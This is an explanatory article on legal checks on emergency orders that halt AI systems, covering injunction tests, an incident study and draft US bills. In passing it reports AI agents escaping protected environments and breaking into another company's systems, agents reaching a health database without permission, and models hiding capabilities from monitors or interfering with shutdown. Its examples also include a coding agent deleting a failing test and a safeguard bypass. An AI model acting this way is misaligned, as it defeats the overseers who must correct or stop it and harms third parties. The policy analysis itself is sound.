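# Checks on emergency powers to halt or restrict AI deployments

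## What an emergency halt is and how it can go wrong

An emergency halt order is a binding order by a court, government agency or minister to suspend, restrict or shut down an AI system immediately, before a full inquiry. Public authorities have long held such powers over aircraft, factories and railways. Their use against AI is new, and much of it relies on laws written for other purposes. An order may cover a whole model or only one use of it, and it may apply to all users or only some. Because the authority acts while the facts are still in dispute, it risks deciding wrongly. A halt that later proves unjustified is a wrongful halt, even if everyone acted in good faith.

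An emergency halt usually stops an AI system that people already use, and the inquiry follows. Licensing requires the inquiry before release. In China, for example, providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A permanent ban is the final decision after an inquiry, while an emergency halt applies only until a decision is made. A fine takes money from a firm but leaves its system running.

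A developer's voluntary pause binds nobody else, and the developer can end it at will. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. Several makers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them) now publish policies on when they would hold a model back. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt machines, found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain no provision for stopping a model already running. A voluntary pause is harder to distinguish from an order when a government pressures a firm. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request and under protest, but there was no order for a court to review.

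### Four legal forms

A court can halt a system by injunction, an order that requires a party to do something or to stop doing it. In an emergency, the judge grants interim relief, a temporary order made before the dispute is decided. The usual American version is the preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial; English law calls it an interim injunction. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for this kind of relief against OpenAI on 28 September 2026. He wanted to stop the company building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. He filed the request in a state circuit court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to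 OpenAI development* (2026). Such a request takes effect only if a judge grants it.

An agency order takes effect at once, and a court reviews it afterwards if somebody challenges it. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX this way on 13 March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before investigators had determined the cause. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, but no others could take off. American law gives this power to some regulators and not others. Perez points out that a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first petition a court, while the environmental regulator can in some cases issue its own order for up to sixty days.

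A ministerial direction comes from a member of the government rather than a judge or a specialist regulator. South Korea has a power of roughly this type, which the head of any central government agency can use when lives are in imminent danger. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 briefing for businesses, reports that one British MP has proposed letting the government shut down a compromised AI system or the data centre running it. Directions can be very fast, but they also leave the decision most open to political influence.

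Officials also use borrowed powers, which legislators wrote for another field. The main example is export control. In June 2026 the US government used it to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Export rules are poorly suited to this use because they depend on who receives a technology. They can cut off harmless users abroad and miss dangerous ones at home. NEPIC notes that Britain's export rules would not directly stop a British company from using British AI.

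### Misuse, overcaution and delay

An emergency halt is misused when an official orders it for a reason the law does not allow. The official may want to punish a company that has angered the government, help its competitor, or censor what its system tells people. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, calls the US Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk "overbroad and retaliatory"; a federal judge quickly blocked it. The label was not a halt order, but an official could also use a halt order to retaliate. Censorship may even be official policy. Chinese rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct unlawful content, and Perez interprets China's stopping provisions as tools for controlling information.

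Overcaution means halting systems whose expected harm is too small to justify the losses the halt would cause. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of catastrophe can justify a halt when a near-certain nuisance does not. A wrongful halt, where the danger turns out not to have been real, is not necessarily overcautious. If an official grounds a fleet because of a one-in-three chance of another crash, that crash probably would not have happened, but the decision may still have been a good one.

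An emergency halt largely harms people who had no part in the dispute. NEPIC gives the hypothetical example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent takes on new clients. The practice might cope without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous, and the provider's contract will usually exclude liability. A real example is the six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling that the US Interior Department imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. A federal court blocked it, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second moratorium with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs. These losses don't prove that the moratorium did more harm than good, because that depends on how likely another blowout was.

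People can fail to act in time without any bad motive, and often without making a decision. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Institutions can also fail to act in time. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of the copyright suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, which had more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 and was still far from resolution. As businesses build on the product, judges find it harder to rule against it. Interim relief is much quicker than ordinary litigation of this kind, as the Anthropic injunction showed. Wilf-Townsend also warns that nobody can tell in advance which side delay will help.

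Measures to prevent misuse can make this last failure more likely. Washington's transit authority long kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. After a death on one of its escalators, Boston's authority ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents on one escalator are weak evidence that the campaign helped, but people are less likely to use a stop button they don't know about.

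Checks on emergency halts make an order harder to get, slower, or riskier for whoever asks for it. This discourages vindictive and nervous officials, but also officials who are right to want a halt. Nobody can reliably tell these officials apart in advance, so the checks have to apply to all of them. How much that matters depends on the hazard. Two more days of argument do little harm when a biased scoring tool has run for years, but could do a lot when an AI agent is spreading through other companies' computers. A check that operates after the order, such as prompt review, delays an urgent halt less than a hearing beforehand does, although fear of liability can still make an official hesitate.

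### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's incident study comes closest to counting these failures, though almost all of its evidence concerns failure to act. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms from AI, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He developed his coding rules on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether a stop would have been feasible. He resolved disagreements between the models partly by his own judgment and partly by rules he had set beforehand. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

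In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Firms' own decisions led to 76 of the 241 stops, the largest share. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, infrastructure providers such as cloud companies cut off 34 systems, and built-in technical cut-offs worked in 32 cases. Public authorities therefore halted the system in about 8 percent of all the incidents. Some of those halts were not emergency orders. The court stops, for example, include a 2020 Italian ruling that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders discriminated unlawfully.

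In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible but unavailable, because 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Perez classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. The 340 deserve more attention than they usually get, because a new halt power does not make people use the means they already have.

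How much of the problem is missing authority and how much is missing technology depends heavily on the kind of harm and on how independently the system acts. In the table below, agentic systems pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision, while assistive systems help a person decide.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
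|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assistive system | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways. A halt law might supply what was missing for a deepfake or a biased risk score, but for a robot or a self-driving car, an order would often have reached someone who had no means of carrying it out in time. This contrast rests on small numbers (35 agentic incidents), and Perez did not plan the breakdown in advance. Of the 51 physical harms where technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems rather than moving machines, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

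The 80 percent figure applies only to incidents in the database, not to AI in general. The database collects things that went wrong, so harms that someone quietly averted are less likely to appear in it. A needless halt of a harmless system would normally not be recorded either, so the data cannot show that misuse and overcaution are rare. The label "no stop" also does not mean that someone should have ordered one. Perez counts the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as an incident without a stop, but no court or agency could have intervened in the seconds available.

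Perez's finding about missing authority is the less reliable of the two. Before he resolved their disagreements, the models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents but on feasibility in only 60 percent. He also instructed them to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms, especially deepfakes, as a legal gap. A version of this rule settled 78 contested cases, and Perez reports that reversing them could lower the legal share from 80 to 68 percent. But both models gave the rule as a reason in 249 of the 506 cases coded as legal gaps, and counting all of those as technical gaps would lower the share to about 41 percent. The finding that most recorded harms continued without a stop is better supported. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the rate was 83 percent.

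Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stopping requirement. That count overstates the number of emergency powers because it includes duties on private firms as well as powers of public bodies. It also leaves out general laws that can halt an AI system, such as export controls and ordinary injunctions, which officials turn to when AI law gives them nothing to use.

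### The safeguards

The law has long-established checks on orders made before the facts are settled. When deciding whether to act early, courts weigh the strength of the applicant's case against the damage that granting or refusing the order would do. A statute can set a trigger, the condition that must be met before an official can order a halt. A strict trigger screens out pretexts but risks delaying a halt until there is proof. An applicant who seeks an order without notice to the other side (ex parte) has a duty of candour to tell the court every material fact and argument, including those against the order.

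To provide compensation, the applicant either gives an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to pay for losses if the order proves wrong, or lodges an injunction bond, which is money or a guarantee for the same purpose. Either may deter a poor applicant with a good case. Time limits make an order lapse on a fixed date unless someone confirms or renews it. Rapid review lets the affected firm seek a stay, which suspends the order during the challenge. A narrow order stops the dangerous use and leaves other uses running, if someone can separate them quickly enough. The choice of decision-maker also matters because judges, specialist agencies and ministers differ in how fast they can act, how well they understand the system, and what they stand to gain from stopping it.

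## How courts decide before the facts are known

A judge must decide a request for interim relief before the evidence has been tested, usually on written statements from witnesses whom no lawyer has cross-examined. English judges concentrate on which losses money could repair later, and try not to predict who will win. American federal judges do predict the outcome, and refuse the order if they think the applicant will probably lose. A third approach, which an American judge condensed into a formula, compares the harm of wrongly granting the order with the harm of wrongly refusing it.

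### The English test

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd* (1975). Cyanamid had a patent on an artificial surgical stitch that dissolves in the body, and it claimed that a product Ethicon was about to launch would infringe the patent. The Court of Appeal refused an interim injunction because Cyanamid had not shown, on the written evidence, that it would probably win. The Lords restored the injunction, and Lord Diplock set out the steps that English judges still follow.

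The applicant must show a serious question to be tried, which means that the claim is not frivolous and has some real prospect of success. Lord Diplock rejected a requirement that the applicant show a better than even chance of winning, because judges would then have to hold a small trial on untested evidence. Next, the judge assumes that the applicant will win at trial and considers whether damages would compensate for the applicant's losses before then. If they would, and the defendant could pay them, the judge normally refuses the injunction, however strong the claim looks. If damages would not be enough, the judge assumes that the defendant will win and considers whether the applicant's undertaking in damages would cover the defendant's losses. If it would, and the applicant could pay, those losses are no reason to refuse the injunction.

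Often money would not fully repair the loss on one side or the other. The judge then weighs the balance of convenience, mainly by comparing the harm to each side that money cannot repair. Lord Diplock advised leaving things as they are if everything else is even. A judge may also consider who has the better case, but only if the harms are similar and undisputed evidence shows that one side's case is far stronger.

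Suppose a charity asks an English court to suspend a medical chatbot, arguing that its advice is killing people. Damages cannot undo deaths, and the charity probably cannot afford to cover a large developer's losses from a suspension. The court therefore has to decide on the balance of convenience. Judges have the most freedom at this stage, and Lord Diplock refused even to list the factors that might matter.

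His reasons for preserving the status quo are more useful. Ethicon's stitch was not yet on the market, so the injunction closed no factories and put nobody out of work. Holding back a new product only postpones its launch, whereas a firm that stops an established business may have to rebuild it. On this reasoning, a court should be more willing to delay an unreleased AI model than to switch off one that people already use. The trial judge also worried that doctors and patients would get used to Ethicon's stitch before trial, and that Cyanamid could not then take it away without damaging its own reputation. Businesses come to depend on AI products in much the same way, which is a reason to decide early.

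The low bar also helps applicants with weak claims. In *Hubbard v Pitt* (1976), summarised in Oxford University Press's *Interim injunctions question*, the Court of Appeal restrained protesters from obstructing an estate agent's premises. The majority found a serious question to be tried and did not require the firm to show that it would probably win. Lord Denning, the senior judge, disagreed with their approach. An applicant with a merely arguable claim could get an AI system suspended in the same way, if the balance of convenience favoured suspension.

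### The American test

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, describes the American burden on applicants as high and contrasts it with Britain, Israel and Poland, where a credible claim is enough in patent and similar cases. The burden comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, home to at least 37 species of marine mammals, until the Navy had completed a full environmental study. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a plaintiff must establish four things:

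- The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning at trial.
- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment or award of money cannot put right.
- The balance of equities, a comparison of the hardship to each side, favours the plaintiff.
- The injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. Roberts called this too lenient. He reasoned that a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy, which a judge should grant only when the plaintiff has clearly shown a right to it. Almost any activity could cause some irreparable harm, so the lower courts' rule would screen out very few requests.

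This point did not decide the case, because the trial judge had found irreparable harm to be a "near certainty". The Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy contested because it thought training crews to find enemy submarines mattered more than the harm to the animals. It relied on sworn statements from senior officers and criticised the lower courts for not deferring to them. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that courts had long used a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal case can make up for a lower likelihood of harm, and that she did not think the decision abolished it. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) notes that federal courts still use different versions of the test.

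The requirement that harm be "likely" makes it very hard to stop a catastrophic but improbable harm. A plaintiff who proves that a model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster has not shown that the disaster is likely. Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in the same waters for forty years, and was not starting a "new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A plaintiff could argue that deploying a new frontier model is that type of activity. But Roberts was discussing a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act, so his remark gives little support to a halt under other laws.

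### Comparing the two possible mistakes

John Leubsdorf, a law professor, argued in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978) that a judge should aim to minimise the irreparable loss of rights that a hasty decision may cause. A judge can cause such a loss by granting an order to someone who turns out not to deserve it, or by refusing one to someone who does. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and the distributor it had dropped. The judge should grant the injunction only if:

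**P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd**

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, so 1 − P is the probability that the defendant will win. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from a wrongful refusal, and the right side is the expected harm from a wrongful grant. In Posner's example, a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning, against the defendant's 60 percent, should still get the injunction if Hp is more than one and a half times Hd.

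Ordering the halt and refusing it carry the same expected harm when P equals Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd). The judge should order the halt if P is above this break-even probability. Hd counts only when the defendant wins, because a defendant who was breaking the law had no right to the profits it lost by stopping. Losses that an undertaking or bond would cover are also excluded, since they are not irreparable.

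In an invented example, a regulator claims that a widely used AI agent has a flaw that will let criminals into payment systems. Suspending the agent costs its developer $40 million a day, so a 14-day halt costs $560 million. If the regulator is right, the halt will avert $10 billion of harm. The break-even probability is 560 ÷ 10,560, or about 5.3 percent. If the developer could fix the flaw in three days, a three-day halt would avert the same harm for $120 million, and the break-even probability would fall to about 1.2 percent.

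These results depend on several assumptions. The regulator wins at trial if the flaw is real and loses if it is not. A real flaw is certain to cause the full $10 billion of harm unless the court orders a halt, which prevents all of it. Only the developer loses money from the halt, its losses are the same every day, and nobody compensates it. The table shows results with some of these assumptions changed.

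| Invented case | Cost of halt | Harm averted if the claim is true | Break-even probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14-day halt | $560 million | $10 billion | 5.3% |
| 3-day halt | $120 million | $10 billion | 1.2% |
| 14-day halt, but a real flaw has only a 10% chance of causing the harm | $560 million | $1 billion on average | 35.9% |
| 14-day halt that also costs users $80 million a day | $1.68 billion | $10 billion | 14.4% |
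| 14-day halt with a much larger alleged harm | $560 million | $1 trillion | 0.06% |

A court should calculate separately how long the halt should last. Suppose the first three days would avert $8 billion of harm and the next eleven would avert only $2 billion more. Those eleven days cost $440 million, so they are worth ordering only if the claim has more than an 18 percent chance of being true. A judge who puts the chance at 10 percent should order three days and extend the halt only if new evidence raises the estimate. Bray similarly recommends that courts put expiry dates on preliminary injunctions more often and ask the parties which future events would show whether to extend them.

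### Weak points in the formula

Nobody knows P, and a judge who has spent a weekend reading expert statements cannot tell a 3 percent chance from an 8 percent one, even though that difference decides the 14-day example. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called Posner's attempt to bring such arithmetic into procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies whom Bray quotes, objects that each quantity covers a range of possible events whose odds keep changing, so it is not a single number even in theory. He still finds the formula helpful because it shows how the factors fit together, but he would prefer that judges use rough grades, such as a strong or weak case and severe or moderate harm.

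Posner wrote that he was not offering a new legal standard and did not want to put judges in a "quantitative straitjacket". A judge often doesn't need an exact figure. In the three-day example, one expert might put the chance that the claim is true at 3 percent and another at 30 percent, but both figures justify the halt. The formula is much less helpful when credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

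An applicant can also make the calculation favor a halt by alleging a large enough disaster. If the alleged harm is $1 trillion, a chance of about one in 1,800 justifies the 14-day halt. If it is human extinction, almost any chance is enough, so the applicant needs hardly any evidence about the model. Defendants can use the same tactic by claiming that a halt would lose a war or delay a cure for cancer. In *Winter*, the enormous stakes were on the defendant's side. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed the safety of the fleet against harm to an unknown number of animals, without estimating how likely the two restrictions were to leave crews unprepared.

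The usual safeguard is to require some minimum of evidence before the judge compares harms. Bray would use the merits as a "negative filter", with the judge refusing the order unless the applicant shows a serious legal question, and only then weighing the harms. This would stop baseless lawsuits, but an applicant with a sound legal claim could still rely on a far-fetched prediction of disaster. For example, an applicant might prove that a developer missed a reporting deadline and then argue that the developer's model could end civilisation. The filter therefore has to cover the evidence of danger as well as the legal claim.

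The *Winter* rule covers the danger, but it requires too high a probability of harm for rare catastrophes. It would rule out a halt for a 6 percent chance of a $10 billion loss, even though refusing the halt costs more on average. A better minimum requirement would be specific evidence about the system, such as test results or incident records. With that evidence, a small chance of harm could be enough. The judge would still have to question the applicant's estimate of the harm, which could be wildly inflated even if the test result were genuine.

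A halt harms users, but they usually have no lawyer in court. Posner added third parties' losses to Hp or Hd, as the fourth row of the table does. This slightly understates users' losses, because they lose the service whether or not the regulator is right. Counting their loss in both cases raises the break-even probability from 14.4 to 15.9 percent. Bray warns that judges tend to give too little weight to people outside the case, because the parties also write the arguments about the public interest. A developer will stress its customers' losses when this helps its defence, but it has no reason to mention people its system is hurting.

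A halt also stops the system's benefits, and Bray counts their loss among the harms. Some benefits are only delayed, as when an office finishes a report a week late, but others are lost permanently, as when a hospital loses a tool that catches dangerous prescriptions and a patient dies. The developer's lost revenue already includes what customers pay, so a judge should add only the value customers get beyond the price, plus the cost of switching to something else. If they can move to a rival product within hours, they lose little, but if that product has the same flaw, the halt averts less harm.

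P is the probability that the plaintiff will win, which may be very different from the probability that the AI system is dangerous. The invented example treats them as the same. But a system can be dangerous without breaking any law, and then P is close to zero however bad the danger is. Courts can halt a system only on legal grounds, so they are a poor substitute for legislation where no law covers the risk.

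### Whether courts are fast enough

Wilf-Townsend argued in May 2026 that courts are too slow for AI. He compared Anthropic's growth with the progress of the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI to show how much money comes to depend on AI while a case drags on. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the lawsuit went from docket entry 1,082, about Microsoft's output logs, to entry 1,266, about an expert's deposition. His proposed remedies include agency rules, clear lines for liability, outside auditors and faster court procedures. He also says judges already have ways to speed up these cases.

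Interim relief is quicker, but it leaves the legal question open, so it does not give businesses the certainty he wants.

A court can refuse an emergency request on the day it is made. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), a man asked the Vermont Superior Court on 4 March to stop OpenAI from changing its model, because he believed the change would harm or destroy four conscious beings inside it. The judge signed his refusal at 6:09 that evening. He found that the man had no right to sue on behalf of the supposed beings, and that the man's own loss was a loss of income, which money could repair. He offered a hearing on a preliminary injunction once OpenAI had received the court papers. The request was easy to refuse, so the case doesn't show how fast a court could decide a difficult one.

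Contested cases have taken far longer. Cyanamid applied for its injunction in March 1973 and got it nearly five months later, after a three-day hearing. The appeals took another year and a half. In the sonar case, the groups sued in March 2007 and won their first injunction in August, but an appeal court suspended it within weeks. The Navy kept training through most of the litigation and was about to finish the exercises when the Supreme Court ruled in November 2008.

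Part of the delay comes from judges having to learn about the technology. The trial judge in the sonar case toured a Navy ship with lawyers from both sides before deciding which restrictions were practical. A judge in an AI case might need a similar demonstration.

Courts can probably act in time against a chatbot that has been giving bad advice for months, but they would struggle to stop an agent that breaks into other companies' computers within hours. A judge could respond that quickly only by hearing the applicant alone, at the risk of being misled. In her dissent, Ginsburg criticized a similar process, in which a White House council excused the Navy from the usual environmental rules five days after the Navy asked. She called this a "hasty decision on a one-sided record".

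### A suit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits are asking a court for a much broader halt. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The next day, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Courts normally grant this kind of injunction at the end of a case, so the groups would need a preliminary injunction to stop development sooner.

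The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The groups allege that OpenAI took days to notice. They also allege that AI agents got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

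The *Winter* test does not bind California's state courts. They use a sliding scale, on which a plaintiff with a stronger legal case can show less harm, and vice versa. But in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) the state's supreme court held that a judge must refuse a preliminary injunction if the plaintiff has no possibility of winning, however great the harm. The groups therefore need a plausible legal claim, and they have the best chance with the hacking, since unauthorised access to computers is already illegal. Their claim against building superintelligence is weaker, because Congress has not banned it.

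The order the groups want is also much broader than their evidence. The incidents at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI and Anthropic systems, but the order would also stop new models at three other companies. The 2010 drilling moratorium failed in court over a similar mismatch. The groups also point to warnings of catastrophe from the companies' own executives. Those warnings make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy, but they are weak evidence of what any particular model will do.

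The harm that the order would prevent is also uncertain, because it would bind only the five companies, and developers elsewhere could continue the same kind of work. Users would lose everything the new models would have done for them, and neither the groups nor the companies can measure that loss. A judge would find it much easier to justify an early order against a particular agent with a record of break-ins.

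## What must be shown before a halt

When judges weigh harms case by case, neither officials nor developers know in advance what will justify a halt. A statute can settle this by defining a trigger with four elements: the kind of harm, its size, how near it must be, and how strong the proof must be. Legislators can be strict about one element and lenient about another, but the strictest element usually determines how often officials can use the power. For example, lowering the required number of deaths makes little difference if officials must still prove that the deaths will happen this week.

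### Risk, incident or breach

Some triggers require a risk of future harm, some an incident that has already happened, and some a breach of a rule. A risk trigger lets an official act before anyone is hurt, but it depends on a prediction, which experts may dispute and a dishonest official can exaggerate.

Incidents are easier to prove, because they leave victims, logs or damaged computers. But waiting for one means accepting the first victims, which makes little sense for a harm that could kill thousands at once. Legislators can reduce this problem by counting warning signs, such as a model's interference with a shutdown instruction, as incidents.

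A breach trigger lets a government halt a deployment because a rule was broken, without predicting harm or showing that anyone has been hurt. China, for example, can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct unlawful content. Perez notes that a European directive on chemical plants similarly obliges governments to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are "seriously deficient". An inspector can check those measures without forecasting an explosion. The weakness of this trigger is that a firm can break a rule harmlessly, or obey every rule and still run something dangerous. Because AI rules are new and leave out many dangers, compliance with them is weak evidence of safety.

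### How the bills define the danger

An incident trigger appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds, and excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing:

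- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

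The definition of escaping control is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably meets it. The bill tries to limit the effect of this breadth by requiring the order to be proportionate to the incident. It sets no standard for how sure the Secretary must be.

The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, requires the Secretary of Commerce to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;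 or evade its developer's or user's control.

Under the single-incident rule, a chatbot whose bad advice kills 100 people one at a time would not qualify. It might qualify under the Kill Switch Act, which does not require the ten deaths in its threshold to come from one event.

The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk rather than the harm. Suppose a model can already help someone build a biological weapon, but an attack would take a year to prepare. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act because the risk is present today. A developer would reply that every real risk is present in that sense, so this reading makes the word useless. A judge might agree and demand some sign that an attack is close. For AI, a better measure of timing is whether a halt would still work after an ordinary inquiry, since switching off a model does not take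 back weapon instructions it has already given out.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, has the same casualty and damage figures but a narrower list of dangers, which leaves out chemical weapons. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

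Critics consider the figures too high. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argues that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the threshold. This objection has limited force, because the threshold concerns expected harm, so a near miss could meet it, and a power meant for catastrophes should rarely have been needed so far. Still, the draft would leave most of the harms in Perez's incident study to other laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the figures were always a compromise and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in have strengthened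 the case for lower ones.

Other texts define the threshold in words rather than figures. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, refers to a "serious and immediate danger". South Korea's power covers imminent harm to life or body, which excludes purely financial harm, however large. The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for businesses that use high-risk systems. Perez notes that they must suspend use when they have "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. This duty falls on the business, which can weigh its own losses. The same standard would be too loose for an official who can shut down other people's systems.

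### The wordings applied to three cases

Suppose researchers publish a method that bypasses a popular model's safeguards and gets it to help break into company networks, but they know of no victims. In a second case, a developer's logs show that its model, in ordinary use, hid its ability to find unknown flaws in programs from the monitoring software, though it has attacked nobody. In a third, an evaluator finds that a model gives amateurs useful help in growing a dangerous virus, but that rivals' public models would help about as much.

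The table gives the likeliest result for each. For the SAFE AI Act and Korea's law, it applies only the phrases quoted above.

| Trigger | Bypass with no known victim | Capability hidden from monitors | Alarming test result that rivals share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | No incident has occurred | Enough for an order | Not enough, because it comes from a test |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Enough if mass harm is foreseeable | Not enough without a link to mass harm | Arguable |
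| Anthropic's draft | Enough only if mass harm is imminent | Not enough without a link to mass harm | Weak unless an attack is near |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably enough if attackers can use it now | Unclear | Serious, but perhaps not immediate |
| Korea's law | Only if it endangers people physically | Not enough | Only if an attack is near |

The bypass case resembles the real dispute of June 2026. The US government justified its export order against Anthropic's models by citing a demonstrated bypass of their safeguards but, as Perez recounts, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lasting order would have required a written explanation of the mass harm the bypass made foreseeable. Under the Kill Switch Act,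 the government probably could not have acted at all, because a user who tricks a model has not caused any of the four incidents.

The hidden capability produces nearly the opposite result. The Kill Switch Act treats concealment as an incident even if it does no damage. This is reasonable, because a model that deceives its monitors makes all the other evidence about it less reliable. But a bill that permits a shutdown over any concealment also covers trivial cases. The more measured FRONTIER Act counts a model's deception of its developer as a "critical safety incident" if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The government can then order an extra assessment of the largest developers, but it cannot halt the model on that ground alone.

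The Kill Switch Act excludes test results as grounds for an order, which protects developers who look for problems. If a failed red-team exercise could shut down a product, companies would have a reason to run fewer exercises. But the exclusion also means that the clearest early evidence cannot justify an order, and it is unclear where testing ends. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that everything they did was still structured testing. The better reading is that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill should make this explicit.

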